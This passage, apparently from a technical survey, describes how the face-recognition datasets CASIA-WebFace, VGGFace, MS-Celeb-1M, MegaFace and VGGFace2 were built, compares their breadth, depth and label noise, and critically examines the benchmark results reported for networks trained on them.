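Next, the group dropped everyone with fewer than 15 pictures. To keep the dataset separate from Labeled Faces in the Wild, they compared the two lists of names by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, and removed the 1,043 people they found on both lists. The final dataset has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, about 47 each. Most of the drop from 38,423 people must therefore have come from the 15-picture minimum, which favoured people who were photographed often.

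The name check was sensible, but it could miss someone who appeared under a stage name in one dataset and a birth name in the other. The group also admitted that they could not guarantee that every label was correct. They suggested that a few wrong labels would do no harm and might even make a network more robust, but they did not test this.

The 97.73 per cent mentioned above came from a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, with some final adjustment on the benchmark's own training photographs. It made 136 errors to DeepFace's 159, although DeepFace combined several networks and Facebook's main collection was about nine times as large. The standard errors are 0.31 and 0.25 percentage points respectively, so it is safer to call the result a draw. Even a draw is hard to reconcile with the claim that data matters more than algorithms, and Yi and colleagues credited their network's deep architecture.

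The dataset soon allowed the kind of comparison that Yi and colleagues had wanted. *Learning Robust Deep Face Representation* (2015) describes a different network, also trained on CASIA-WebFace, that scored 97.77 per cent by comparing embeddings directly. Yi and colleagues had scored 96.13 per cent with the same method, without the final adjustment. The new design reduced the number of wrong answers from about 232 to 134, and because both networks used the same training set, a larger private collection could not explain the improvement.

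### VGGFace

Parkhi and colleagues at Oxford wanted far more pictures of each person than IMDb galleries could supply, so they used the site only for names and found the photographs through search engines. According to *VGG Face*, a page from Adam Harvey's Exposing.ai project, the work had support from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

"Deep Face Recognition" (2015), which introduced the VGGFace dataset, started with the 2,500 most popular men and 2,500 most popular women on IMDb and downloaded 200 pictures of each from Google Image Search. Human annotators kept a name only if about 90 per cent of its pictures showed the right person. This excluded people with common names and people with few photographs online, leaving 3,250. People who appeared in Labeled Faces in the Wild or in YouTube Faces, a companion benchmark made from video clips, were then removed, which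 left 2,622.

The VGGFace team searched Google and Bing for each person's name, with and without the word "actor" after it, and collected 2,000 pictures per person. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish each person's 50 top-ranked search results from everyone else's, then used it to rank the 2,000 pictures. They kept the top 1,000 for each person, which gives the 2.6 million images usually quoted for VGGFace.

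Software then removed near-duplicates, such as copies with different colours or added text, which left about 1.6 million pictures. A neural network ranked each person's remaining pictures by how likely they were to show that person, and annotators approved or rejected them in blocks of 200 instead of one by one. Fewer than a million images remained. The whole process took only about 14 days of human work.

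Parkhi and colleagues got higher scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild by training on the full 2.6 million images than by training on the checked subset. The full set was much bigger, and the annotators may also have removed correct but difficult pictures along with the mislabeled ones. However, *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018) later concluded that a noisy training set would have to be a few orders of magnitude larger than a clean one to work as well.

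The best VGGFace network scored 98.95 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 63 wrong answers. In Parkhi and colleagues' comparison, Google's FaceNet made about 68 errors without its extra alignment step and only 22 with it, after training on about 77 times as many photographs. On YouTube Faces, VGGFace scored 97.3 per cent and FaceNet 95.1. A public dataset was clearly enough to compete on the public benchmarks. So few errors remained on Labeled Faces in the Wild that it could hardly show whether Google's other 197 million photographs had improved recognition further.

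The group released VGGFace as a list of web addresses, many of which later stopped working. VGGFace has many more photographs of each person than CASIA-WebFace, up to 1,000, but only a quarter as many people. Building MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and VGGFace2 would involve the same choice between more people and more photographs of each, on a larger scale.

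## More people or more photographs of each: MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and VGGFace2

VGGFace and the MegaFace training set differ far more in how many people they show than in how many photographs they contain. VGGFace has 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, or about a thousand of each person. The MegaFace training set, which appeared a year later, has 4.7 million photographs of some 672,000 people, or about seven of each.

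Breadth is the number of people in a dataset, and depth is the number of photographs per person. Breadth multiplied by average depth gives the total number of photographs, which is what "size" means in most papers.

The number of people in a dataset and the number of photographs of each person both matter for training. More photographs of each person show the network the same face at different ages, from different angles and in different light, while more people give it more faces to tell apart. For example, a dataset of 1,000 people with 1,000 photographs each and one of 100,000 people with 10 each would both contain a million photographs. The first would have about 500 million same-person pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2 for each person) and the second only 4.5 million, but the second would have 100 times as many people.

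A fair comparison of breadth and depth has to hold the total number of images constant. Bansal, Castillo and colleagues (2017), in *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification*, did this by dividing the images in CASIA-WebFace almost equally, with the most photographed people in one half and everyone else in the other. The deep half has 247,196 images of 1,738 people, about 142 each, and the broad half has 247,218 images of 8,437 people, about 29 each. (The two counts of people add up to 400 fewer than the dataset's usual total, so one of them is probably a misprint.) A small network learned better from the broad half, though with other datasets a much larger network did better on the deep half.

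The average number of photographs per person can also mislead, because a few people have thousands online and most have hardly any, a pattern known as a long tail. Wang and Deng (2018), in *Deep Face Recognition: A Survey*, describe the large datasets as sampling this distribution in different ways. VGGFace and VGGFace2 include only heavily photographed people. MS-Celeb-1M has at most about 100 photographs of each person. The MegaFace training set includes everyone with at least three photographs, and its most photographed person has 2,469.

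"Broad" and "deep" are also relative terms. Wang and Deng classify MS-Celeb-1M as broad, yet it has about twice as many photographs per person as CASIA-WebFace.

### Growth from 2007 to 2018

The table covers the best-known public collections of still photographs. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *VGGFace2*, compiled many of the figures.

| Year | Dataset | People | Images | Images per person | Source of the photographs |
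|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 5,749 | 13,233 | 2.3 | Yahoo News |
| 2014 | FaceScrub | 530 | 107,818 | 203 | Web searches for celebrities |
| 2014 | CelebFaces+ | 10,177 | 202,599 | 19.9 | Search engines |
| 2014 | CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 494,414 | 46.8 | IMDb |
| 2015 | VGGFace | 2,622 | 2.6 million | 1,000 | Google and Bing |
| 2015 | MegaFace benchmark | About 690,000 | 1,027,060 | 1.5 | Flickr |
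| 2016 | MegaFace training set | 672,057 | 4,753,320 | 7.1 | Flickr |
| 2016 | MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | About 10 million | 100 | Search engines |
| 2018 | VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 3.31 million | 362.6 | Google |
| 2018 | IMDb-Face | 59,000 | 1.7 million | 29 | IMDb |

Several later lists treat the CelebFaces photographs, private in 2014, as public.

The number of people in these datasets and the number of photographs of each person did not grow together. VGGFace has more photographs per person than CASIA-WebFace but fewer people. The MegaFace training set has 256 times as many people as VGGFace but less than a hundredth as many photographs of each. MS-Celeb-1M comes closest to being large in both respects, with nearly ten times as many people as CASIA-WebFace and twice as many photographs of each. Its makers achieved this by not checking the labels.

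Raji and Fried found a similar jump across the 133 datasets in their survey. The average dataset from 2007 to 2014 has 46,308 images of 4,078 people, while the average dataset made after 2014 has 2.6 million images of 75,726 people. The average number of images grew about 57-fold and the average number of people about 19-fold.

A few very large datasets dominate these averages. Celeb 500k, from 2018, has 50 million images, more than two-fifths of all the images in the later group, while the smallest dataset in that group has 642 images. The average of 75,726 people must also leave out the NIST test set of 14.4 million people, because 45 datasets with that average would have only 3.4 million people in total. The survey's dataset counts for its four periods add up to 120, not 133. The averages are good evidence that the largest datasets became enormous, but we can learn little from them about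 a typical one.

### MS-Celeb-1M

*MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), from Microsoft, introduced an unusual task in which a system had to name the person in a photograph from a list of a million celebrities and specify which of several people with the same name it meant. The list identified people by their keys in Freebase, a public knowledge base that gives every entry a unique key, so the actress Anne Hathaway has a different key from Shakespeare's wife. The keys made it possible to include people with common names, whom VGGFace had dropped, although a search engine could still mix up their photographs.

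They built the training set in three steps:

1. Freebase had more than 50 million entries. The team picked out those for real people and dropped anyone whose appearance was unknown or unclear.
2. They ranked the remaining people by how often web pages mentioned them and kept the top million.
3. They took the 100,000 most mentioned and collected about 100 pictures of each from search engines, or about 10 million in all.

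The ranking favoured people for whom a search engine was likely to find enough pictures. The people at the top of the list each appear in more than a million web documents, but over 90 per cent of the million people on it appear in fewer than 30. Guo and colleagues stopped at 100,000 people because they lacked the time and resources to go further.

The same steep drop complicated the choice of people for the test. Picking people in proportion to their mentions would have produced a test made up almost entirely of stars. Picking everyone with equal probability would have filled it with people whom few users would ever look up. As a compromise, Guo and colleagues made each person's chance of selection proportional to

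*f*′ = *f*^(1/√5)

where *f* is the number of documents that mention the person. The exponent is about 0.45, and they settled on it by trial. Without it, someone with a million mentions would be 100,000 times as likely to enter the test as someone with ten. With it, the ratio falls to about 170. About a quarter of the 1,500 people they selected came from the less famous 90 per cent of the list.

Guo and colleagues labelled the test photographs themselves. They collected about 30 candidates for each person, using the name alone, the name with a profession, and the name in other languages. At least two team members judged each candidate, and they opened the original web page when they were unsure. They spent hundreds of hours labelling about 30,000 images and kept two per person.

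They did not check any of the 10 million training images by hand. They said that the job was too big, that neural networks can tolerate some wrong labels, and that finding those labels automatically was a worthwhile research problem. Their paper shows one of the mistakes, a picture filed under Steve Jobs that blended a photograph of Jobs with one of Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film.

The first reason is hard to dispute. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues report that their annotators, working at full speed, could find and box the right person in 180 to 300 images an hour. At that rate, 10 million images would take 33,000 to 56,000 hours.

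The second reason is weaker. Lin, Chen and Chellappa (2017), in *A Proximity-Aware Hierarchical Clustering of Faces*, tried to continue training an existing network on the uncleaned images, but the training failed. They then used software to group each person's photographs by resemblance and removed groups in which the main person had fewer than 30 pictures. Training worked on the remaining images, about 3.5 million of 58,207 people. Guo and colleagues had trained a network on all 100,000 people, but only by first training it on the 500 with the most images. They attributed the difficulty to the number of people rather than to wrong labels.

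Lin and colleagues started from 8,456,240 images rather than 10 million, covering 99,892 people with about 85 images each. The difference may be because they used the aligned version of the faces, which Microsoft supplied along with an unaligned version.

Even a cleaned version can overstate both breadth and depth. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, examined MS1MV3, a widely used refinement of MS-Celeb-1M with 5,179,510 images and 93,431 identities. They looked for two kinds of repetition:

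- **Split identities.** One person may have two or more labels. For each label, software averaged the embeddings of its most typical photographs and compared the result with those of its nearest neighbours. When two averages were very close, it compared individual photographs, and it counted the labels as one person only if several different pictures on each side matched. It found 1,887 groups of labels that each appeared to belong to a single person.
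- **Near-duplicates.** Software reduced each image to a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, then looked for similar codes under the same label. At the setting that worked best in training, 15 per cent of the images were surplus copies.

Merging the split identities and then removing the copies leaves 4,357,935 images of 91,468 people. The average number of images per person falls from 55 to 48, and accuracy hardly changed in the tests Dias and colleagues ran. Their detectors make mistakes, so these totals are estimates.

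### The MegaFace benchmark

The University of Washington produced two different collections called MegaFace. The first, a benchmark, was built to test searches among a million strangers, so it needed photographs of many people but very few of each.

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues thought a million celebrities would be hard to find, and they also wanted pictures of ordinary people. Yahoo had recently released about 100 million photographs from its photo-sharing site Flickr. The users who uploaded them had chosen Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions.

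To include as many different people as possible, the MegaFace team used software that cycled through roughly 500,000 Flickr users. On the first pass, it took each user's first photograph with a face larger than 50 by 50 pixels and kept every face in it above that size. It then made another pass for a second photograph from each user, and continued until it had 1,296,079 faces. Taking many photographs from one user at a time would have repeatedly brought in the same family and friends. The team collected more than a million faces because up to a fifth of the detections might not be faces. It then removed false detections with a stricter detector and discarded blurry faces, which left 1,027,060.

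The figure of 690,572 people in MegaFace is an estimate, because nobody identified the people in the photographs. In *MegaFace*, the first paper on the dataset, Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015) counted the faces in one photograph from each of 178,452 users and assumed that everyone in a group photograph is a different person. Faces in the users' other photographs could be new people or repeats. The method also assumes that nobody appears in the chosen photographs of two users, which may be false if two guests photographed the same wedding, but errors in the count hardly matter for distractors.

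Miller and colleagues looked through 1,500 of the photographs and judged that 6 per cent were very blurry, had very low resolution or did not show a face.

The people to be found in the test come from two other datasets, in which the identities are known. The organisers took 80 celebrities from FaceScrub, with 50 photographs each, and 82 people from FG-NET, a collection of 975 photographs made for studying ageing. Each search uses one photograph of a person to find another photograph of the same person hidden among the distractors.

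### The MegaFace training set

Entrants to the first MegaFace challenge could train on any data they had, including private collections, which again made their methods hard to compare. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, therefore made a training set that everyone in a second challenge had to use. They went back to the Flickr release for the photographs, but Flickr users had not said who was in their pictures.

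Software first searched all 100 million photographs for faces and skipped accounts with fewer than 30 photographs. It found about 40 million faces in 130,154 accounts, an average of 307 per account. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman tried grouping all 40 million at once, but the groups they inspected were wrong. Recognition works much better among a few hundred faces, so they grouped the faces in each account separately.

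They made three assumptions: nobody appears in more than one account, nobody appears twice in one photograph, and a person needs at least three photographs to count as an identity. They knew of exceptions, such as celebrities and collages. The software then worked through each account as follows:

1. It computed an embedding for every face, using a network trained on VGGFace.
2. It measured the distance between every pair of embeddings and took the average, *D*.
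3. It linked two faces if they came from different photographs and the distance between them was less than *βD*, where *β* is a fixed number.
4. It treated all faces joined by a chain of links as one person.
5. It discarded any group with fewer than three faces.

Suppose the average distance in an account is 0.9 and *β* is 0.55, so the software links faces less than about 0.5 apart. An account holder's sister appears in three photographs. The first and second are 0.3 apart, the second and third 0.4, and the first and third 0.6. The first and third are too far apart to be linked directly, but both are linked to the second, so all three go into one group. This is useful when somebody's appearance changes gradually, but it can also merge two people if one ambiguous picture lies between them. This can happen even when both people are in the same photograph, because the rule against linking faces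 from the same photograph covers only direct links.

The threshold depends on each account's average because distances varied so much between accounts that no fixed value suited them all. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman give *β* as 5.5. That value would link almost any two faces in an account, so it may be a misprint for 0.55.

The first results contained two kinds of error. Some groups were rubbish, because very small faces and things that were not faces tend to have similar embeddings. Other groups were mostly right but had a few strangers in them. In both cases the faces in a group are further apart than usual, so the software calculated the average distance *d* within each group and flagged the group if

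|*d* − median| / MAD > 1.5

The median is the middle value of *d* across all the groups. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the middle value of how far the groups lie from that median. If five groups have average distances of 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.60, the median is 0.25 and the MAD is 0.03. The last group scores 11.7, and the others score no more than 1. Because the calculation uses middle values, one very bad group cannot shift the standard used to score the rest.

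The software then applied the same test to the faces within each flagged group and removed those furthest from the others. If a group still failed, the software discarded it entirely.

These filters removed nearly nine-tenths of the 40 million faces. Of those removed, 69 per cent were in groups of one or two, 27 per cent were in groups that still mixed different people, and 4 per cent were other people's faces removed from otherwise consistent groups. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman examined 50 of the rejected images and found that 14 were not faces and 36 showed people who appeared no more than twice in the account. The finished training set has 4,753,320 faces in 672,057 groups, with between 3 and 2,469 faces in each.

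Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman tuned the method on artificial accounts made by mixing labelled faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and FG-NET with random Flickr faces. On these accounts, 98 per cent of the faces in a group belonged to the right person. Real Flickr accounts are probably harder, since they contain relatives who look alike and children whose faces change as they grow up.

The 672,057 identities are groups of similar pictures, and the number of people is probably smaller. Someone who appears in two accounts becomes two identities, as does someone whose childhood and adult pictures the software failed to connect. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* reports that the method also favours small groups of near-identical images, such as frames from one video, so some identities contain less variety than their number of photographs suggests. Splitting one person into two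 identities does more harm than including near-identical images, because training then pushes apart the embeddings of photographs that show the same person.

Researchers often confuse the two MegaFace collections. The MegaFace row in Cao and colleagues' table combines the benchmark's 690,572 people with the training set's 4.7 million images, although their text gives the correct number of people for the training set, 672,057. The mistake is easy to miss because the average is about seven images per person with either number. Besides the training set, MegaFace's second challenge included a million new distractors, all from Flickr accounts not used for the training set.

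### VGGFace2

The Oxford group that had made VGGFace wanted VGGFace2 to include more people, to show each at a wide range of ages and head positions, and to have very few wrong labels. Cao and colleagues started with names from Freebase, as Microsoft had, but checked them before collecting most of the pictures.

| Stage | People left | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial list, 100 images per name | 500,000 | 50 million |
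| Names checked, new images downloaded | 9,244 | 12.94 million |
| Face detection | 9,244 | 7.31 million |
| Removal of likely wrong people | 9,244 | 6.99 million |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 9,244 | 5.45 million |
| Final checks by people and software | 9,131 | 3.31 million |

For each of 500,000 public figures, the group downloaded 100 pictures from Google Image Search. As with VGGFace, annotators kept a name only if about 90 per cent of its pictures showed one person, which again ruled out shared names and people with few pictures online. This check took three months, eliminated 98 per cent of the names, and affected who is in the dataset far more than any later filter did.

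The group then downloaded 1,000 pictures for each remaining name. Search engines tend to put well-lit, front-facing portraits first, so the group searched twice more, adding "sideview" to the name the first time and "very young" the second. It took 200 pictures from each of these searches, for a total of 1,400 per person.

**Face detection.** Software searched each picture for a face and marked the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. This stage removed 5.63 million images, more than any later one.

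To remove pictures of the wrong people, the group trained a classifier on each person's top search results, as it had for VGGFace, this time using the top 100. The classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1. After looking through the results for 500 people, the group removed everything below 0.5, only about 320,000 images.

This filter may have worked against the extra searches. It learned each face from the top search results, so it could give a low score to an unusual picture, such as a profile or a childhood photograph, even if it showed the right person. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* makes a similar criticism of the matching step in CASIA-WebFace.

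Software grouped near-duplicate images and kept one from each group, which removed another 1.54 million. This step is meant to remove images such as successive frames of one video, which the MegaFace method tends to collect.

In its final checks, the group looked for people who were on the list twice, such as the musician will.i.am, who also appeared as William James Adams. It trained a network on half of each person's pictures and tested it on the other half. If the network kept confusing two names, they might belong to one person. The group removed 19 names at this point and another 94 that had fewer than 80 pictures left, which brought the total to 9,131.

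The other problem was people who are usually photographed together, such as couples and members of a band. A classifier trained on pictures of both could give the wrong person a very high score. The group divided each person's pictures into high, middle and low scores. If the high-scoring pictures showed several people, annotators checked everything by hand. If they showed only one, annotators checked just the low-scoring pictures, and a retrained classifier sorted the middle ones. This took 21 days. The group aimed for more than 96 per cent of each person's pictures to be correct.

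The final VGGFace2 dataset has between 80 and 843 pictures of each person, with 8,631 people in the training set and 500 in the test set. It has three and a half times as many people as VGGFace, but about a third as many pictures of each. However, Cao and colleagues count only about 305 pictures per person in the hand-checked part of VGGFace, so VGGFace2 has slightly more per person on a like-for-like comparison.

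Adding more people while keeping the labels clean took a lot of manual work. IMDb-Face has more than six times as many people as VGGFace2 but only about 29 pictures of each, and 50 annotators spent a month going through 2 million images for it. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) points out that companies find it easier to add people than to add pictures of each person. University groups that rely on search engines face a different limit, since only famous people have hundreds of pictures online under their own names. Researchers can also combine datasets, as Cao and colleagues did when they trained some of their networks first on MS-Celeb-1M, for its breadth, and then on VGGFace2, for its depth.

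## What larger datasets changed in the learned face embedding

As training sets grew, face-recognition networks became far better at finding one person among a million strangers and at matching photographs taken from different angles. It is less clear which change was responsible, because the newer datasets had more people, more photographs of each person or fewer wrong labels, often two of these at once, and the networks were also improving.

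A network trained on more people must learn to tell more faces apart, and with more photographs of each person it can learn which differences between them to ignore. If a photograph is mislabelled, training moves its embedding towards those of the wrong person.

### Searching among a million strangers

These improvements could barely show in scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild. A false match rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 1,000 false matches in every search of a million strangers, but it lowers a system's score on the pair test by only 0.05 percentage points. Measuring lower rates requires larger tests. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) cites a "rule of ten", under which an estimate based on ten errors is uncertain by about 62 per cent in either direction. To see ten errors at a false match rate of one in 100,000, a laboratory needs about a million different-person pairs.

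Distractors also affect systems that rank a gallery without using a threshold. Suppose that a share *q* of strangers look more like the probe, as far as the system can tell, than the right person's gallery photograph does. With *N* distractors, the chance that none of them takes first place is

(1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose the chance *q* that a given distractor outranks the right person is one in a million for one system and one in ten million for another. With ten distractors, both systems rank the right person first in more than 99.99 per cent of searches. With a million distractors, the first system succeeds in 37 per cent of searches and the second in 90 per cent. Real photographs vary in difficulty, so real scores fall more gradually as distractors are added.

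The first MegaFace entrants were much less accurate with a million distractors than with ten. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues report that the leading systems all scored above 95 per cent with ten distractors, a test they consider equivalent to Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows how often each entrant ranked the right person first among a million.

| Entrant | Training photographs | People | Celebrities (FaceScrub) | Ageing photographs (FG-NET) |
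|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTechLAB, large set | 18.4 million | 200,000 | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| FaceNet, newer version | Over 500 million | Over 10 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| FaceAll | 838,776 | 17,452 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,495 | 5,772 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| NTechLAB, small set | 494,414 | 10,575 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 5,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

A simple hand-designed method that scores 70 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild dropped below 10 per cent.

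The systems with the most training photographs did best, but the entrants also used different networks. NTechLAB's two entries come closest to a controlled comparison. The entry trained on the larger set scored 15 points higher on the celebrities and 24 points higher on FG-NET. Google had at least 27 times as many photographs as NTechLAB's larger set but came second on the celebrities. Its big lead on FG-NET may be due more to what its photographs showed than to how many it had. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues suggest that some groups had trained on celebrities and others on photographs across a range of ages.

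Some weaknesses also appeared only with the large gallery. The angle of the head made little difference to accuracy with 1,000 distractors, but with a million, accuracy fell clearly when the two photographs showed the head at different angles. People under 20 were harder to recognise than adults, as were people whose two photographs were taken many years apart.

Entrants to the second MegaFace challenge all had to train on the same 4.7 million Flickr photographs. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman list three groups that entered both challenges, and emphasise that 3DiVi improved from 33.7 to 57.0 per cent on the celebrities. The other two got worse, with GRCCV falling from 77.1 to 75.8 per cent and SphereFace from 75.8 to 58.9. SphereFace had earlier trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has about a tenth as many images as the Flickr set and less than a sixtieth as many people. The comparison is rough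 because the two challenges used different distractors, but a fall of 17 points suggests that a bigger and broader training set is not always better.

Computing limits may have contributed. Every identity needs its own reference list during training, so each step takes more computation as the number of people grows. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman could train their network to sort only 20,000 people at a time. None of their four baseline systems found more than 5.4 per cent of the celebrities. *GIF* (2025) proposes replacing each identity's label with a code whose parts several people share, so that computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

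### One network, three training sets

Cao and colleagues trained the same 50-layer network, ResNet-50, from scratch separately on VGGFace, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2. They also trained a copy on MS-Celeb-1M first and then on VGGFace2.

| Measure | VGGFace | MS-Celeb-1M | VGGFace2 | MS-Celeb-1M, then VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on VGGFace2's own test set | 10.6% | 5.6% | 3.9% | – |
| IJB-A: same-person comparisons accepted at a 0.1% false match rate | 62.0% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
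| IJB-A: the same at a 10% false match rate | 95.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| IJB-B: the same at a 0.001% false match rate | 34.2% | 54.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Average similarity, frontal to profile | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.62 | – |
| Average similarity, young to mature | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.55 | – |

IJB-A (IARPA Janus Benchmark A) is the benchmark in which people drew the boxes around faces, and IJB-B is a larger successor with 1,845 people. Models trained on VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M score the same at the loosest threshold, but their scores diverge as the threshold gets stricter. On IJB-A, the margins of error are 1.9 points for VGGFace2 and 3.0 for MS-Celeb-1M, so the 4.4-point gap would not be very convincing by itself, but the ten-point gap on IJB-B makes it much more convincing.

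Cao and colleagues argue that MS-Celeb-1M concentrates on differences between people, which makes it worse for matching across pose and age than VGGFace2, with its many varied photographs of each person. But VGGFace has the most photographs per person of the three datasets, up to 1,000, and networks trained on it did worst on every accuracy test. Networks trained on VGGFace2, which has three and a half times as many people as VGGFace, did better, so the results don't show that photographs per person matter more than the number of people.

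The comparison with MS-Celeb-1M is harder to interpret because VGGFace2 has more photographs per person, far fewer wrong labels and, thanks to the extra searches for "sideview" and "very young", more profiles and childhood pictures. The first test in the table also favours VGGFace2, since its 500 test people came through the same searches and filters as its training photographs. The group set aside 50 photographs of each test person and trained a classifier on the network's embeddings of the rest. The error is the share of the 50 that the classifier assigned to someone else.

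The similarity scores are limited evidence of a better embedding because they only compare photographs of the same person. For the pose test, the group averaged the embeddings of five photographs of a person from one angle and compared the result with the average from another angle, for 300 people. The age test did the same for 100 people who looked younger than 34 in one set of photographs and older in the other. A network could score well on both tests by placing everyone's face close together. For example, a network that gives the same person 0.45 and strangers 0.05 is much better at telling people apart than one that gives 0.6 and 0.5.

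In the group's own results, the network trained on VGGFace gave higher same-person similarity than the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M for every combination of poses and ages, yet its error on people from the same test set was nearly twice as high. Similarity scores alone are therefore a poor way to compare networks, and the drop in similarity when the match gets harder is more informative. When a frontal view is matched with a profile instead of another frontal view, similarity drops by about 17 per cent for both VGGFace and MS-Celeb-1M, and by about 10 per cent for VGGFace2. This suggests that training on VGGFace2 helped the network handle turned heads better, and that the breadth of MS-Celeb-1M did no particular harm.

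A better network helped almost as much as more data. An improved version of ResNet-50, trained only on VGGFace2, accepted 90.4 per cent of same-person comparisons on IJB-A at the 0.1 per cent false match rate. The original ResNet-50, with MS-Celeb-1M added to its training data, accepted 90.8 per cent.

### Breadth and depth at equal size

Bansal and colleagues divided both CASIA-WebFace and UMDFaces, a collection from the University of Maryland, into deep and broad halves. In UMDFaces, the deep half had 2,142 people with about 67 images each, and the broad half had 4,092 people with about 35 each. A small network did better on all three benchmarks they tried when trained on the broad half of either dataset. ResNet-101, a much larger network, did better when trained on the deep halves of UMDFaces and MS-Celeb-1M.

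Both networks used the same halves of UMDFaces, so the reversal there must come from the networks or how they were trained. The best mix of people and photographs therefore depends on the network. *Face Recognition* (2018), a survey apparently describing the same study, omits this qualification and says that wider datasets give better accuracy for a given number of images.

Splitting people by how many photographs they have also splits them by fame, and famous people's photographs may differ in other ways. Artificial faces avoid this problem because researchers can choose how many people to generate and how many pictures of each. *SynFace* (2021) compared networks trained on two artificial sets of 50,000 images each, and accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 4.37 percentage points higher with the set that had more people. All of these networks scored below 92 per cent, so the result may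 not apply to stronger ones.

More photographs of a person help only if they show something new. Bansal and colleagues tested this with stills and video frames of the same people. A network trained on 140,000 video frames did much worse than one trained on 140,000 stills, because neighbouring frames look alike. A network trained on about a million frames still did worse than the one trained on stills when the test consisted of stills, but it did better when the test included video. Training on both the stills and the million frames gave the best results on every test.

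Masi, Trãn and colleagues (2016), in *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces*, added variety without collecting new photographs. They started with CASIA-WebFace and kept its 10,575 people. Software estimated the angle of each head, wrapped the photograph around a three-dimensional model of a face and produced new pictures from other angles, up to near-profile. The software chose at random among ten head shapes, none of them the person's own. It also made a version of each photograph with the mouth closed. The number of images rose from 494,414 to 2,472,070, or from about 47 to 234 per person.

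| Training images | Labeled Faces in the Wild | IJB-A: accepted at a 1% false match rate | IJB-A: right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.31% | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| With new poses | 97.01% | 84.9% | 86.3% |
| With new poses, head shapes and closed mouths | 98.06% | 86.6% | 87.2% |

Most of the improvement on IJB-A came from the new poses. The rendered pictures contained no new information about what these people look like from the side, since the software used only a generic head. They seem to have helped the network learn how turning a head changes a picture, which applies to anyone.

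The size of the benefit probably depends on the network. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) tested a different network with a version of CASIA-WebFace enlarged by added poses and found an improvement of only 0.03 percentage points. The same paper reports lower accuracy with VGGFace than with CASIA-WebFace. The version of VGGFace it used had about four times as many images but only about a quarter as many people.

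### What wrong labels cost

Bansal and colleagues note that the makers of VGGFace and MS-Celeb-1M left some wrong labels in their data, hoping to make networks more robust. To test this idea, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the images in two other datasets. On most tests, networks trained on the original labels did best, and performance fell slightly with 2 or 5 per cent mislabelled and clearly with 10 per cent. On IJB-A, however, some wrong labels appeared to help. The researchers suspect that some of its video frames barely resemble the person they show, so a network trained on mislabelled pictures copes with them better.

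For *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of error to the manually checked IMDb-Face dataset. In one experiment they labelled photographs with the name of someone else in the dataset. In another they replaced photographs with pictures of people who weren't in it. The first kind of error harmed recognition more. This makes sense because training then pulls a photograph's embedding towards the wrong person and away from the right one.

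They also tested whether enough correct labels could make up for the wrong ones. They kept between 100,000 and a million correctly labelled images and added up to five times as many mislabelled ones. The network's accuracy fell well below what it had achieved with the correctly labelled images alone.

In their most practical experiment, which used real errors, they cleaned samples of MS-Celeb-1M and the MegaFace training set by hand, then trained the same network on the original and cleaned versions. The scores below show how often the network, trained with the strictest of three losses, ranked the right celebrity first among MegaFace's million distractors.

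| Training set | People | Images | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, full | 96,000 | 8.6 million | 73.99% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, sample | 46,000 | 3.7 million | 70.56% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned sample | 46,000 | 1.76 million | 73.53% |
| MegaFace, full | 670,000 | 4.7 million | 66.95% |
| MegaFace, sample | 270,000 | 2.7 million | 63.12% |
| MegaFace, cleaned sample | 270,000 | 1.5 million | 68.88% |

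Cleaning removed roughly half the images but improved the results by an average of 4.14 points across the three losses. However, the paper's conclusion that noisy data must be "a few orders" larger to match clean data is much stronger than its results support. The cleaned MS-Celeb-1M sample nearly matched a full set about five times its size, and the cleaned MegaFace sample beat a full set about three times its size.

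The same network scored 84.06 per cent when trained on IMDb-Face, which has 1.7 million images of 59,000 people. The cleaned MS-Celeb-1M sample is similar in size and breadth, so clean labels alone cannot explain a lead of more than ten points. Wang, Chen and colleagues point to the many film stills in IMDb-Face, whereas search engines favour well-lit portraits. They had also checked IMDb-Face with a slower and more accurate method.

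IMDb-Face's lead over MS-Celeb-1M may not be general. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two datasets on MegaFace with a different network and loss, the order was reversed: training on uncleaned MS-Celeb-1M gave 97.67 per cent, and training on IMDb-Face gave 93.48. Both scores are so much higher than before that the two teams may have used different versions of the test.

### WebFace260M and the limits of size

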